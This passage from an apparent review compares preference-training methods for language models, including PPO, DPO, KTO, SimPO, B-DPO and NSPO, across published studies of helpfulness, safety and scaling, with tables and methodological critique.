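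The gap was much wider on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems. PPO raised the 34B model's success rate from 15.2% to 22.4%, while the DPO model solved none of the problems and often wrote meaningless code. But PPO's reward came from running the model's own programs against tests, while DPO trained on a fixed set of right and wrong programs. The result is therefore better evidence that reliable feedback on a model's own attempts helps than that PPO is a better way to learn human preferences.

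In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave the two methods more equal information. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2, and used five preference datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. For each dataset, they trained one copy of the model with DPO and another with PPO, fitting PPO's reward model to the same pairs. Scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, and the SFT model scored 56.8.

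| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher overall on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points. On average, it led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The two methods were practically equal in factual knowledge and instruction following.

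Some of these averages depend heavily on one dataset. PPO was 12.1 points safer than DPO on the Chatbot Arena data, but slightly less safe on average across the other four datasets. Most of PPO's reasoning lead comes from the Nectar dataset. Only its coding lead appears on all five. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of PPO's advantage.

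### A larger study with the opposite result

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. They started with 2B Gemma models that had already undergone SFT for one of two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts or answering HH-RLHF prompts. Every algorithm got the same compute budget and a search over three values for each of three settings.

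IPO, DPO, GRPO, REINFORCE and best-of-N cloning performed best, and PPO was not among the leaders. REINFORCE is related to PPO but is older and simpler. It raises an answer's probability in proportion to its reward, without PPO's clipping rule. Best-of-N cloning is essentially the rejection sampling that Meta used for its Llama chat models.

Several differences in design help explain why this contradicts the 2024 studies.

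Spangher's study used online DPO, which collects new pairs during training, whereas Ivison and colleagues used fixed pairs. Xu and colleagues tested a similar iterative DPO, in which the model writes new answers each round and a reward model labels them. In GPT-4's judgments, PPO led standard DPO by 12 points and iterative DPO by 8. When a separate reward model that neither method had trained on scored the answers, iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap between standard DPO and PPO. A good part of PPO's advantage in 2024 therefore seems to come from training on the model's own answers, which Spangher's DPO also did.

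The two studies also used different tasks. PPO's most consistent advantage in the Ivison study was in coding, which Spangher and colleagues didn't test. Ivison and colleagues found a difference of only 0.1 points on instruction following, which is closer to the tasks Spangher and colleagues used.

The reward model was also small, with 2B parameters. Spangher and colleagues report that training with a reward model gets harder as both models shrink, and that some of their models earned high rewards while repeating the same output. But REINFORCE and GRPO used the same reward model and did well, so its size alone can't explain PPO's lower rank. Spangher and colleagues suggest that PPO restricts the model too much because it applies both a clipping rule and a KL penalty. Their search for PPO settings also left out batch size, but that probably matters less here than in programming, since larger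 batches didn't change Xu's results on HH-RLHF.

Finally, the measurement was much weaker than the number of training runs suggests. A 7B Gemma model compared each method's answers with the SFT model's on 200 prompts, and its verdicts were about 70% accurate. If the judge errs equally often in both directions and there are no ties, a true win rate of $w$ will appear as

$$0.7\,w + 0.3\,(1-w) = 0.3 + 0.4\,w$$

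so a real difference of 10 points between two methods shrinks to 4. With 200 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two such win rates is about 5 points. The researchers chose 200 prompts to detect whether a method beat the SFT model, which is a much easier question than whether DPO beat PPO. They also used reward and ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, and these gave roughly the same leaders. The study is good evidence that simpler methods can compete with PPO on a 2B model, but weak evidence for any exact order among them.

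### Data effects are larger than method effects

Ivison and colleagues also compared 14 preference datasets by training the 13B model on each with DPO. The average score ranged from 51.5 with the 2024 Chatbot Arena data to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. This 9.5-point difference is more than 13 times the average gap between PPO and DPO.

However, comparing the best and worst of 14 results with the average gap between two methods exaggerates how much more the dataset matters. A fairer measure is the typical difference between two datasets picked at random from the 14, which is about 2.5 points, still more than three times the effect of the method. The datasets range from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs, but size doesn't explain the ranking, since UltraFeedback beat several much larger datasets.

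Relabelling the same answers can matter as much as changing the method. UltraFeedback includes an overall rating of each answer and separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. DPO scored 60.3 when the overall rating decided which answer was preferred, and 61.0 when the average of the separate ratings did. That 0.7-point difference equals PPO's average lead over DPO.

PPO's results also depend on the reward model. Replacing the 13B reward model with a 70B one raised the average from 62.2 to 62.8 and the GSM8K score from 53 to 58. Training the 13B reward model on a larger mixture of preferences raised its score on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank answers, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the chat model trained with it averaged 61.6, slightly below the original 62.2.

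### Why DPO depends so much on its pairs

Xu and colleagues give a simple example of how DPO can go wrong when its preference data covers few of the possible answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The only preference pair says that the first answer is better than the second. If the new model gives them probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

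$$\log\!\Big(1 + \big(\tfrac{b}{a}\big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. A model that gives the first answer every time achieves this, but so does one that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time, although the data contains nothing about the third answer. PPO can't produce the second model, because the reference model never gives the third answer and the KL penalty would therefore be infinite.

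PPO and DPO have the same optimum in theory only if the preference data covers enough of the possible answers. An extreme example, in which some answers have zero probability and the loss reaches zero, shows why DPO might favour answers unlike any in its data when that coverage is missing. A real language model gives almost every answer some probability, and training stops long before the loss gets that low.

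The researchers then tested DPO on SafeRLHF, a preference dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They started from Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and improved the data step by step. Each DPO row below includes the changes in the rows above it. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model and is relative to another released model.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
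|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| SFT on the dataset's safe answers first | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Pairs with two unsafe answers removed | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Pairs with two safe answers removed | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| PPO without these changes | 99.5% | +1.69 |

Changing the starting checkpoint and the preference pairs improved DPO's safety by 40 points, leaving it less than 4 points behind PPO. The last step removed the pairs that ranked two safe answers by helpfulness, and the model's helpfulness fell sharply.

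PPO still had one advantage in these results, which is that it reached high safety without any of the cleaning. A developer with mixed-quality data and a good reward model may find PPO less sensitive to flaws in the data. Iterative DPO also reached 99.9% safety but remained less helpful than PPO, with a helpfulness score of −2.96.

### Safety after training on general preferences

Li and colleagues studied how training on general preference data, not chosen to target any particular fault, affects the trustworthiness of three Pythia models and Llama 7B. PPO and DPO gave much the same results.

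The clearest improvement was in recognizing immoral acts. The models classified 983 short descriptions of immoral behaviour as either against human morality or not. Before alignment, they missed 56.8% on average. After SFT and PPO they missed 38.3%, and after SFT and DPO they missed 40.3%.

Other results were worse or unchanged:

- **Bias.** The models agreed with fewer than 40% of 1,152 stereotyped statements before alignment and with more than 80% afterwards. SFT caused most of the change.
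- **Truthfulness.** Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%, again mostly because of SFT.
- **Privacy.** Models revealed personal information that a user had asked them to protect about 12% more often. Most of this increase came from PPO and DPO.
- **Toxicity.** SFT raised it slightly and preference training lowered it again, with little net change.

Li and colleagues suggest that training on helpfulness makes models more inclined to agree with users. This could also explain part of the improvement on the ethics test. Every act in that test was wrong, so a model that always answered "yes, this is against human morality" would have scored perfectly. In the bias test, "yes" was always the bad answer. A shift towards saying yes would therefore improve the ethics score and worsen the bias score without changing the model's moral judgement. Including some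 harmless acts in the ethics test would have helped to distinguish better moral judgement from a greater tendency to say yes.

The toxicity result has a simpler cause. SFT imitates the preferred answers in the training data, including the toxic ones, while PPO and DPO also learn from the contrast with the rejected answers, which are toxic more often. A toxicity classifier rated 8.6% of the rejected answers as highly toxic, compared with 5.7% of the preferred ones.

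The study offers little basis for choosing between PPO and DPO. The two-point difference between them on wrong acts is small compared with the changes both methods caused, and Li and colleagues used recommended settings instead of tuning each method.

### Safety after training on safety data

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, included safety data and compared more methods. They started from an SFT version of the original LLaMA 7B and trained copies with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on about 9,700 general preference examples and 10,800 safety examples. They also tested best-of-N sampling, which leaves the SFT model unchanged and uses PPO's reward model to pick the best of 16 answers.

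The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully. The safety training data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, so the other two columns test whether safety carries over to new kinds of request.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-N sampling | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
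| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

Models trained with any of the four methods look fairly safe on requests like those in their training data. On new kinds of requests, the PPO and DPO models were much safer than the others, and the ORPO models were the least safe.

DPO's strong result fits the findings of Xu and colleagues. Janiak and colleagues kept only safety examples in which one answer was safe and the other unsafe, much like the filtering that had helped DPO before. They also kept a separate set of general preference data, so the filtering did not remove all the information about helpfulness.

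ORPO may have done poorly for Janiak and colleagues partly because they trained it from an SFT checkpoint and kept the SFT term in its loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues had found that this worked much worse than dropping the term, and Janiak and colleagues also suspect the term is to blame. Their result therefore counts against this form of ORPO, but not necessarily against its preference term.

The DPO and PPO models differed more in style than in safety. DPO refusals more often explained the danger or offered a safe alternative, but DPO answers to ordinary questions were also longer, so a developer could reasonably prefer either method.

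The order changed on a second model, Qwen2, on which the researchers did not run PPO. KTO answered 1.7%, 16.9% and 15.8% of harmful requests on the three datasets, while DPO answered 7.3%, 42.4% and 42.1%. ORPO was again last of the three methods. DPO was therefore safer than KTO on the first model but less safe on Qwen2, although Janiak and colleagues describe the trade-offs as consistent across the two. The paper lists only one setting per method, so differences in tuning could account for some of the reversal.

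The judge was Llama 3.1 70B. People checked a sample of its verdicts and agreed with it to very different degrees depending on what it was judging:

| Dimension | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Safety | 98.4% |
| Offering alternatives when refusing | 84.8% |
| Factual accuracy | 77.6% |
| Conciseness | 63.2% |

The safety figure is reassuring, but the people checked answers from four other chat models, including Llama 3.1 70B itself, rather than from the aligned 7B models. The judge may make different mistakes on the 7B models' answers. High agreement would also have been easy to reach if the four chat models rarely gave harmful answers.

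It is also unclear from the study whether the safest models were the most overcautious. Almost all the reported false-refusal rates were below 3%, but the prompts were ordinary instructions, not harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The judge agreed with GPT-4o about false refusals almost every time in one check, but with the smaller GPT-4o-mini only about half the time.

### Two proposed safety methods

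Papers that introduce a new safety method usually report that it beats several older ones. B-DPO and NSPO are recent examples that start from released 7B or 8B chat models.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO overfits because a model often finds one answer in a pair easier to connect with the prompt than the other. They measure this by how much seeing the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token, which they treat as the mutual information $I(x,y)$ between prompt and answer. Their method, B-DPO, then multiplies the two parts of the DPO loss by weights:

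$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\lambda_w s_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\lambda_l s_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \lambda_w = \frac{2\,I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha} + I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}$$

The weight $\lambda_l$ has the same form with $I(x,y_w)$ in the numerator, so the two weights add up to 2. With $\alpha = 1.5$, if the preferred answer has twice the mutual information of the rejected one, their weights are 0.52 and 1.48 respectively. Training therefore gives less weight to the answer that the model already associates more strongly with the prompt. Another factor keeps the overall size of the updates similar to DPO's.

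Three 7B models were trained with each method on 20,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows the share of StrongREJECT's 313 plain harmful requests that received a safe answer. SafeDPO is an earlier variant of DPO designed for safety.

| Model | Before training | DPO | SafeDPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 80.5% | 84.0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 47.1% | 70.3% | 72.2% | 73.5% |
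| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 67.5% | 78.9% | 80.5% | 85.6% |

B-DPO also did best on the other three safety tests for all three models, and its scores on general benchmarks stayed close to DPO's. The gains vary a good deal. On StrongREJECT, B-DPO gave safe answers to 25 more requests than DPO did when the model was Qwen2, but only 10 more when it was Mistral. The paper gives no error bars for these results.

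The comparison favours B-DPO in one way, because the researchers chose $\alpha$ using StrongREJECT scores on Qwen2, the test and model that show the largest gain. The baselines used the same learning rate as B-DPO on each model, which may not suit all of them. The evidence for the proposed cause is weaker than that for the method. Training Mistral on the more balanced half of the data instead of the less balanced half improved its StrongREJECT score by only 1.28 points, or four requests.

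NSPO aims to avoid the alignment tax. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, start with GRPO, remove its KL penalty, and restrict the directions in which training can change the model. To find the permitted directions, they run 1,000 examples of general tasks through the model and record the vectors that enter each layer. Call a layer's weight matrix $W$, the recorded vectors $K$ and the change made by safety training $\Delta$. If $\Delta K = 0$, then

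$$(W + \Delta)K = WK$$

and the layer treats those general examples exactly as before. NSPO projects each update onto directions that nearly satisfy this condition. The layer can still change how it responds to other inputs, such as harmful requests.

The table compares NSPO with DPO trained on safety labels and with W-DOOR, another safety method. The first two score columns are attack success rates, so lower is better.

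| Model and training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.5% | 34.2% | 75.4% |
| + DPO | 5.7% | 14.8% | 62.6% |
| + W-DOOR | 2.8% | 30.5% | 71.1% |
| + NSPO | 0.2% | 16.8% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 13.8% | 41.9% | 81.7% |
| + DPO | 18.3% | 40.9% | 80.7% |
| + W-DOOR | 0.5% | 15.0% | 57.9% |
| + NSPO | 0.5% | 19.5% | 82.0% |

Of the three methods, only NSPO greatly improved safety on both models without reducing mathematical ability, though it was not the safest in every column. The GSM8K result calls for some caution because the examples used to find the protected directions included GSM8K problems. MMLU scores also barely changed, even though those examples included no MMLU problems.

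The comparison between NSPO and DPO changes the training data as well as the method. The NSPO model trained on its own answers, with rewards from the 12B safety classifier Llama Guard 4, while the DPO model trained on the dataset's fixed answers and labels. An experiment with three versions of GRPO isolates the effect of the projection better. GRPO without a KL penalty made the model safe but reduced its general ability. Adding the penalty restored most of that ability but made the model much less safe. Replacing the penalty with the projection preserved both safety and general ability, which is the best evidence that the projection itself works.

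Neither paper tests over-refusal. Niu and colleagues used seven sets of harmful requests, and Zhao and colleagues used only the unsafe half of XSTest.

Both sets of results also come from the teams that proposed the methods. Niu and colleagues have published their code, which should make an outside test easier. Until another team repeats the experiments with tuned baselines and an over-refusal test, the exact size of the gains will be less certain than the general finding that DPO can be improved.

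### Training on written principles

Constitutional AI uses a model to apply written principles to answers. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, used seven scholars instead. Over about a year, the scholars turned a framework of Islamic ethical, theological and legal principles into about 2,800 example answers and 5,400 preference pairs, in Arabic and English. The study therefore tests principle-based data on a small open model, but not AI feedback.

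Three versions of a Gemma 3 4B model went through SFT and then DPO on a large general dataset. One version used only that dataset, another added the new example answers to SFT, and the last also added the new preference pairs to DPO. Three senior scholars then compared the models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written them.

The scholars preferred the model trained on the example answers in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. The rest were ties or cases where both answers failed. This preference came from adding a few thousand examples to a training set of nearly three million. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

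Adding the preference pairs brought no statistically significant further gain. The scholars preferred the model with both kinds of data in 28.0% of judgements and the one with only the new examples in 20.9% ($p = 0.166$). Because all three models had a DPO stage, this shows only that these extra pairs added little that the evaluation could detect, not that DPO adds nothing to SFT.

One likely reason is that the pairs repeated much of what the example answers had already taught. Scholars had written or approved the preferred answer in 91% of the pairs, and the prompts came from the same collection. The measurement was also poorly suited to detecting a small difference, because the scholars' agreement on this comparison was barely above chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.036, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

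The larger result is harder to interpret because longer answers tended to win, and the model with the new examples averaged 340 words per answer, compared with 152 for the baseline. Some of the extra length was intended, because answers under the framework are supposed to give context and treat scholarly disagreement fairly. The three judges had also led the teams that developed the framework, so they were well placed to recognize answers that followed it but were not independent of the project.

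### The results side by side

The table lists the main result of each study. "Ahead" refers only to the methods that the study compared.

| Study | Model | Training data | Ahead | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | HH-RLHF | PPO | GPT-4 preferred PPO 42% of the time and DPO 30% |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | SafeRLHF | PPO | 99.5% safe answers, against 95.8% for DPO on filtered pairs |
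| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B | Five preference datasets | PPO | Average of 11 benchmarks, 0.7 points above DPO |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B | Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF | IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning | Win rate against the SFT model, reward and ROUGE |
| Li and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B to 6.9B and Llama 7B | HH-RLHF | PPO and DPO about equal | Missed 38.3% (PPO) and 40.3% (DPO) of wrong acts |
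| Janiak and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | AlpacaFarm and PKU-SafeRLHF | DPO and PPO | Share of harmful requests answered |
| Janiak and colleagues | Qwen2 | AlpacaFarm and PKU-SafeRLHF | KTO (PPO not tested) | Share of harmful requests answered |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2, Mistral and Vicuna, all 7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | B-DPO | Safe answers on StrongREJECT, 3 to 8 points above DPO |
| Niu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | NSPO | Attack success rate and general benchmarks together |
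| Sencar and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | General data plus principle-based examples and pairs | Added examples; added pairs inconclusive | Scholars' blind preferences on 150 questions |

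## Does a ranking found at one model size hold at another?

Most of the controlled experiments described so far used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and many deployed models are much larger. Li, whose March 2026 study supplied some of the GSM8K scores quoted earlier, tested the same alignment methods at four model sizes. The ranking nearly reversed between 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

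### A reversal between 1.5B and 7B

Li trained Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Instruct models at 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. SFT trained the models to imitate the reference solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of model-generated answers. Li used the same learning rate for every size and method, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 for every preference method. The table shows the share of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems solved.

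| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

SFT was the best of the five offline methods at 1.5B and the worst at 7B, where it barely beat the starting model. SimPO went from worst to best. Nine of the ten possible pairs of methods changed order between the two sizes. GRPO did best of all at 1.5B, but Li did not run it at the two larger sizes, so the results don't show whether its lead would have lasted.

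The methods differed much less on tests the models had not been trained for. At 1.5B, the gap between the best and worst methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K, 0.54 on MATH, and 0.47 on the average of three general tests (ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande). At 7B, the gap was 9.4 points on GSM8K and 0.71 on the general tests. The order on MATH also differed, but this means little because each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

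Li concludes that the choice of method matters mainly on the trained task. The results fit that conclusion, but the training was narrow. At 1.5B, every method's general average stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's, so these averages could differ only slightly between methods. Training on broad preference data could produce larger differences.

### Right answers in the wrong format

The scores above use strict matching, which accepts an answer only if the final number follows four hash signs, as in GSM8K's reference solutions. Flexible matching takes the last number in the response. A correct response ending "so the baker has 22 rolls left" would fail strict matching but pass flexible matching.

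Flexible matching raises the 3B starting model's score from 10.7% to 62.9%, so the dip at 3B in the first table comes mostly from the formatting failure noted earlier. Whether training appears to have helped also depends on the matching rule. In Li's original 3B run, SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%.

Here are the flexible scores that Li gives in an appendix:

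| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.6% | 44.3% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 49.8% | 42.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.3% | – | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | – | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 43.1% | 40.6% | 81.0% |

Under this rule, SimPO drops from first to fourth at 7B, and its lead over SFT shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.7. SimPO scores below DPO at all three sizes. The most striking part of the reversal therefore depends on the scoring rule.

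A smaller reversal remains between SFT and DPO. SFT was 5.8 points ahead at 1.5B and 1.4 ahead at 3B, but 4.7 behind at 7B. The training data may explain this better than size itself. SFT used the same reference solutions for every model, and a 7B model that already solves three-quarters of the problems may have little to learn from imitating those solutions. If each model generated its own preference pairs for DPO, as Li's description suggests, the larger models would have trained on better pairs.

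Li agrees that format drives the reversal at 7B, but attributes this to scale. Li argues that a 7B model reasons well enough that the ranking depends on formatting, and that SimPO learns the format more freely because it has no reference model. Li cites SimPO's strict score at 7B, which is 4.9 points above its flexible score. But good formatting alone would make the two scores equal. A higher strict score probably means that some responses gave the right answer in the right form and then continued to another number, which is closer to a failure to stop than to good formatting.

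### What else changed with size

Li trained the 7B models with LoRA, the memory-saving method described earlier, and the smaller ones in full. To check whether this difference caused the reversal, Li trained the 3B model both ways. SFT scored 18.4% with full training and 18.0% with LoRA, DPO scored 14.4% and 16.0%, and SimPO scored 6.9% with both. Li concludes that LoRA is unlikely to explain the results at 7B.

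This check is sensible but weak. Strict scores at 3B mostly reflect formatting, so they may not show how LoRA affects mathematical ability. Li also acknowledges that LoRA's effect at 7B is uncertain without a full-training run at that size. SimPO's two scores at 3B are identical to two decimal places, and so are SFT's if one uses the original full-training run. This could be chance, but two different training procedures would rarely produce exactly the same number of correct answers twice, so the check is worth repeating.

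SFT, DPO and SimPO each took 12 to 13 minutes to train at 3B, with or without LoRA, and 330 to 360 minutes at 7B. Training took about 27 times as long for a model little more than twice the size, and the settings Li lists don't explain why. The 7B runs may just have been inefficient, but if they processed more data, the comparison changed the amount of training as well as the model size.

Each 7B score effectively comes from a single run. Li found that, because of a software error, the random seed had no effect on training, so supposedly separate runs were copies of each other. After fixing the error, Li repeated the 1.5B experiments three times and some of the 3B ones once or twice, and the order of the methods held. Li did not repeat the 7B experiments. SimPO's original run at 1.5B had scored 43.4%, nearly five points above the average of its three repeats, so single runs could easily put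 the top methods in the wrong order at 7B. Variation between runs is less likely to explain the whole nine-point gap between SimPO and SFT.

Prompting also varied, with no worked examples before each question for the 0.5B models and eight for the 1.5B and 7B models. That can't explain a reversal between 1.5B and 7B, but it means size isn't the only difference across the four sets of results. Li doesn't specify the prompt for 3B. If it had no worked examples, that would help explain why the model so often missed the required format.

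SimPO's settings may also have held it back at the smaller sizes. Li set the minimum margin in its loss to 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred answer reaches that margin only when its average log-probability per token is higher by

$$\frac{0.5}{0.1} = 5$$

which means that its tokens are typically about 148 times as probable as those of the rejected answer. This is a very demanding target. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who tuned $\beta$ for each method, could hardly separate SimPO from DPO at 3B. And since Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO's best learning rate generally fell as Qwen3 models grew beyond 1.7B, using one setting at every size can favour different methods at different sizes.

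Finally, all the models came from one family, and Alibaba had already post-trained them. Li defends this choice by arguing that most practitioners start from such models. But the formatting trouble at 3B looks specific to that model, and another family might have shown no dip.

Li advises developers to test methods at the size they intend to deploy, because rankings at 3B and below did not predict those at 7B. This is good advice whatever caused the reversal. Li also recommends SimPO at 7B and above, but that recommendation has much less support because it rests on one run per method and on strict matching.

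### Anthropic's comparisons in 2022

Researchers worried about extrapolating from small models before DPO existed. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured the alignment tax on Anthropic models of up to 52B by comparing each model before and after RLHF on seven tests of knowledge and language, including MMLU and HellaSwag. Small models got worse. The 13B and 52B models improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, and did about as well as before when it contained some. In a footnote, the researchers warned that alignment work on small models alone could mislead anyone who naively extrapolated from it.

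The improvement depended on whether the prompt included worked examples, which suggests that part of it came from understanding what kind of answer was needed, something the examples would otherwise have shown. The size at which the alignment tax disappeared is also specific to those models. Developers now train small models on far more text, so an 8B model from 2026 may behave more like a much larger model from 2022.

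Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, compared several safety methods at 2.7B, 13B and 52B. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly. The study had 324 paid workers hold open-ended conversations with the models, which produced 38,961 attacks. The workers did not know which of four kinds of model they were attacking:

- a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt
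- a model prompted with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
- a rejection-sampling model, which wrote 16 answers and kept the two that a preference model scored as least harmful
- an RLHF model trained to score well under the same kind of preference model

The researchers used the preference model to score each conversation by its most harmful answer. By this measure, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three kinds of model showed no trend. Rejection sampling was safest at the smaller sizes, but RLHF had caught up by 52B. Testing only 2.7B models would therefore have shown a clear lead for rejection sampling and missed the tie at 52B.

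However, RLHF had trained the models to raise the score that showed this trend. Ganguli and colleagues found no clear trend with size when they used the attackers' own ratings of their success. Those ratings are noisy, and the noise could hide a real trend. People who reviewed a sample of the conversations often disagreed about what counted as a success (Fleiss' kappa of 0.32). Larger RLHF models also learned from larger preference models. The rejection-sampling models tended to avoid harm by giving evasive answers, which a harmlessness score does not penalize.

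### Evidence from 70B models

Few published experiments compare alignment methods both above 30B and on a smaller model. Some of the best recent evidence comes from Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (2025) compares DPO with QRPO, a method that trains on how an answer's reward ranks against the rewards of ten answers from the starting model. The two did about equally well at 8B, and QRPO did better at 70B. The developers chose QRPO for both sizes but switched to DPO for the next version.

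For that version, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of running DPO. Offline DPO used answers from 24 other models. In online DPO, a judge model scored answers during training. A mixture used both offline and online preference pairs at each step. The table shows average benchmark scores, which are comparable only within a column because the test suites and starting points differ between columns.

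| Training | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 51.4 | 54.0 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 55.5 |
| Mixture | 55.5 | 55.6 |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | – |

Offline DPO came last at 8B and first at 70B. As in Li's study, the starting models differed in more than size. The 8B runs started from an SFT checkpoint, while the 70B runs started from a model that had also been trained with reinforcement learning and had come to write short answers. Offline DPO raised the 70B model's average answer length from 253 to 501 tokens, while the other two methods left it near 240.

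Much of offline DPO's lead came from the chat tests, where it scored 39.5 and the others scored about 24. Its longer answers may have helped raise that score. But it scored about five points lower than the others on knowledge, and 10.6% of its outputs were degenerate, compared with 1.1% for the mixture and 2.2% for online DPO.

The 70B runs with online data also used the learning rate and $\beta$ that worked best at 8B. In a separate experiment with the older Apertus 70B model, those settings lowered the coding score from 60.5 to 44.3. A lower learning rate with a larger $\beta$ avoided that drop and raised the overall average by up to 1.5 points more. That difference is more than twice offline DPO's 0.6-point lead over online DPO, so better settings might have changed the order again.

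Another apparent effect of size came from a configuration mistake. The last training stage of the 8B model teaches it to follow a published charter of principles. A judge model writes feedback on each answer, and the chat model learns to give the probabilities it would have given had it seen that feedback. At 70B the stage seemed to harm mathematical ability, so the developers left it out of the release. They later traced the harm to inconsistent settings in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. After they fixed the settings, the stage was stable and slightly improved the charter score, though it still helped less than at 8B.

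Preference training as a whole had a much more consistent benefit, raising the average score by 5.5 points for the final 8B model and 5.9 for the 70B. In the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 checkpoints described earlier, the direction of DPO's effect on safety was also consistent across sizes within each family, though it differed between the two families.

### Using a 7B or 8B result to predict a larger model

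For a 70B model in the same family, trained on similar data, a good controlled comparison at 7B or 8B gives a reasonable guess about the direction of large effects, such as whether adding a preference stage will raise chat scores. It gives little confidence in the order of methods that are a few points apart, and even less in reusing the same settings. Pairwise losses had a clear advantage at 8B but not at 3B, and that advantage could fade in larger models if Gorbatovski and colleagues are right that it comes from limited capacity.

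Testing three or more sizes would show whether the gap between two methods changes steadily. Suppose that method A scores 6 points below method B at 1B, 2 points below at 4B, and 2 points above at 16B. With $N$ as the number of parameters in billions, the gap $g$ follows

$$g(N) = -6 + 4\log_4 N$$

and the formula predicts that A will lead by 6 points at 64B. Two sizes can't reveal whether such a formula is any good, because a straight line fits any two points. A third point can contradict it, and a run at 64B would test the prediction directly.

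Testing more model sizes helps only if the rest of the experiment stays the same. In Li's strict scores, SimPO trailed DPO by 7.9 points at 0.5B, 10.4 at 1.5B and 7.5 at 3B, then led by 2.0 at 7B. The first three gaps don't suggest a coming reversal. Between 3B and 7B, LoRA also replaced full training and the training time jumped, so it is hard to attribute the reversal to size.

A better study would use LoRA at every size or at none, keep the prompt fixed, report both strict and flexible scores, and repeat each run with new seeds. It would also tune each method separately at every size, with the same search budget, and include a second model family. The smaller sizes are affordable. Li's whole study took about 235 GPU-hours and cost roughly $705. Large models are the main expense. The final online DPO run for Apertus 1.5 needed 24 computing nodes at 8B and 144 at 70B, for up to 12 hours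 each. A research group could therefore compare all the methods at three small sizes, publish a prediction for a larger one, and then test the prediction by training models of 30B or more with only the two leading methods.

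## How large must a difference be before it counts?

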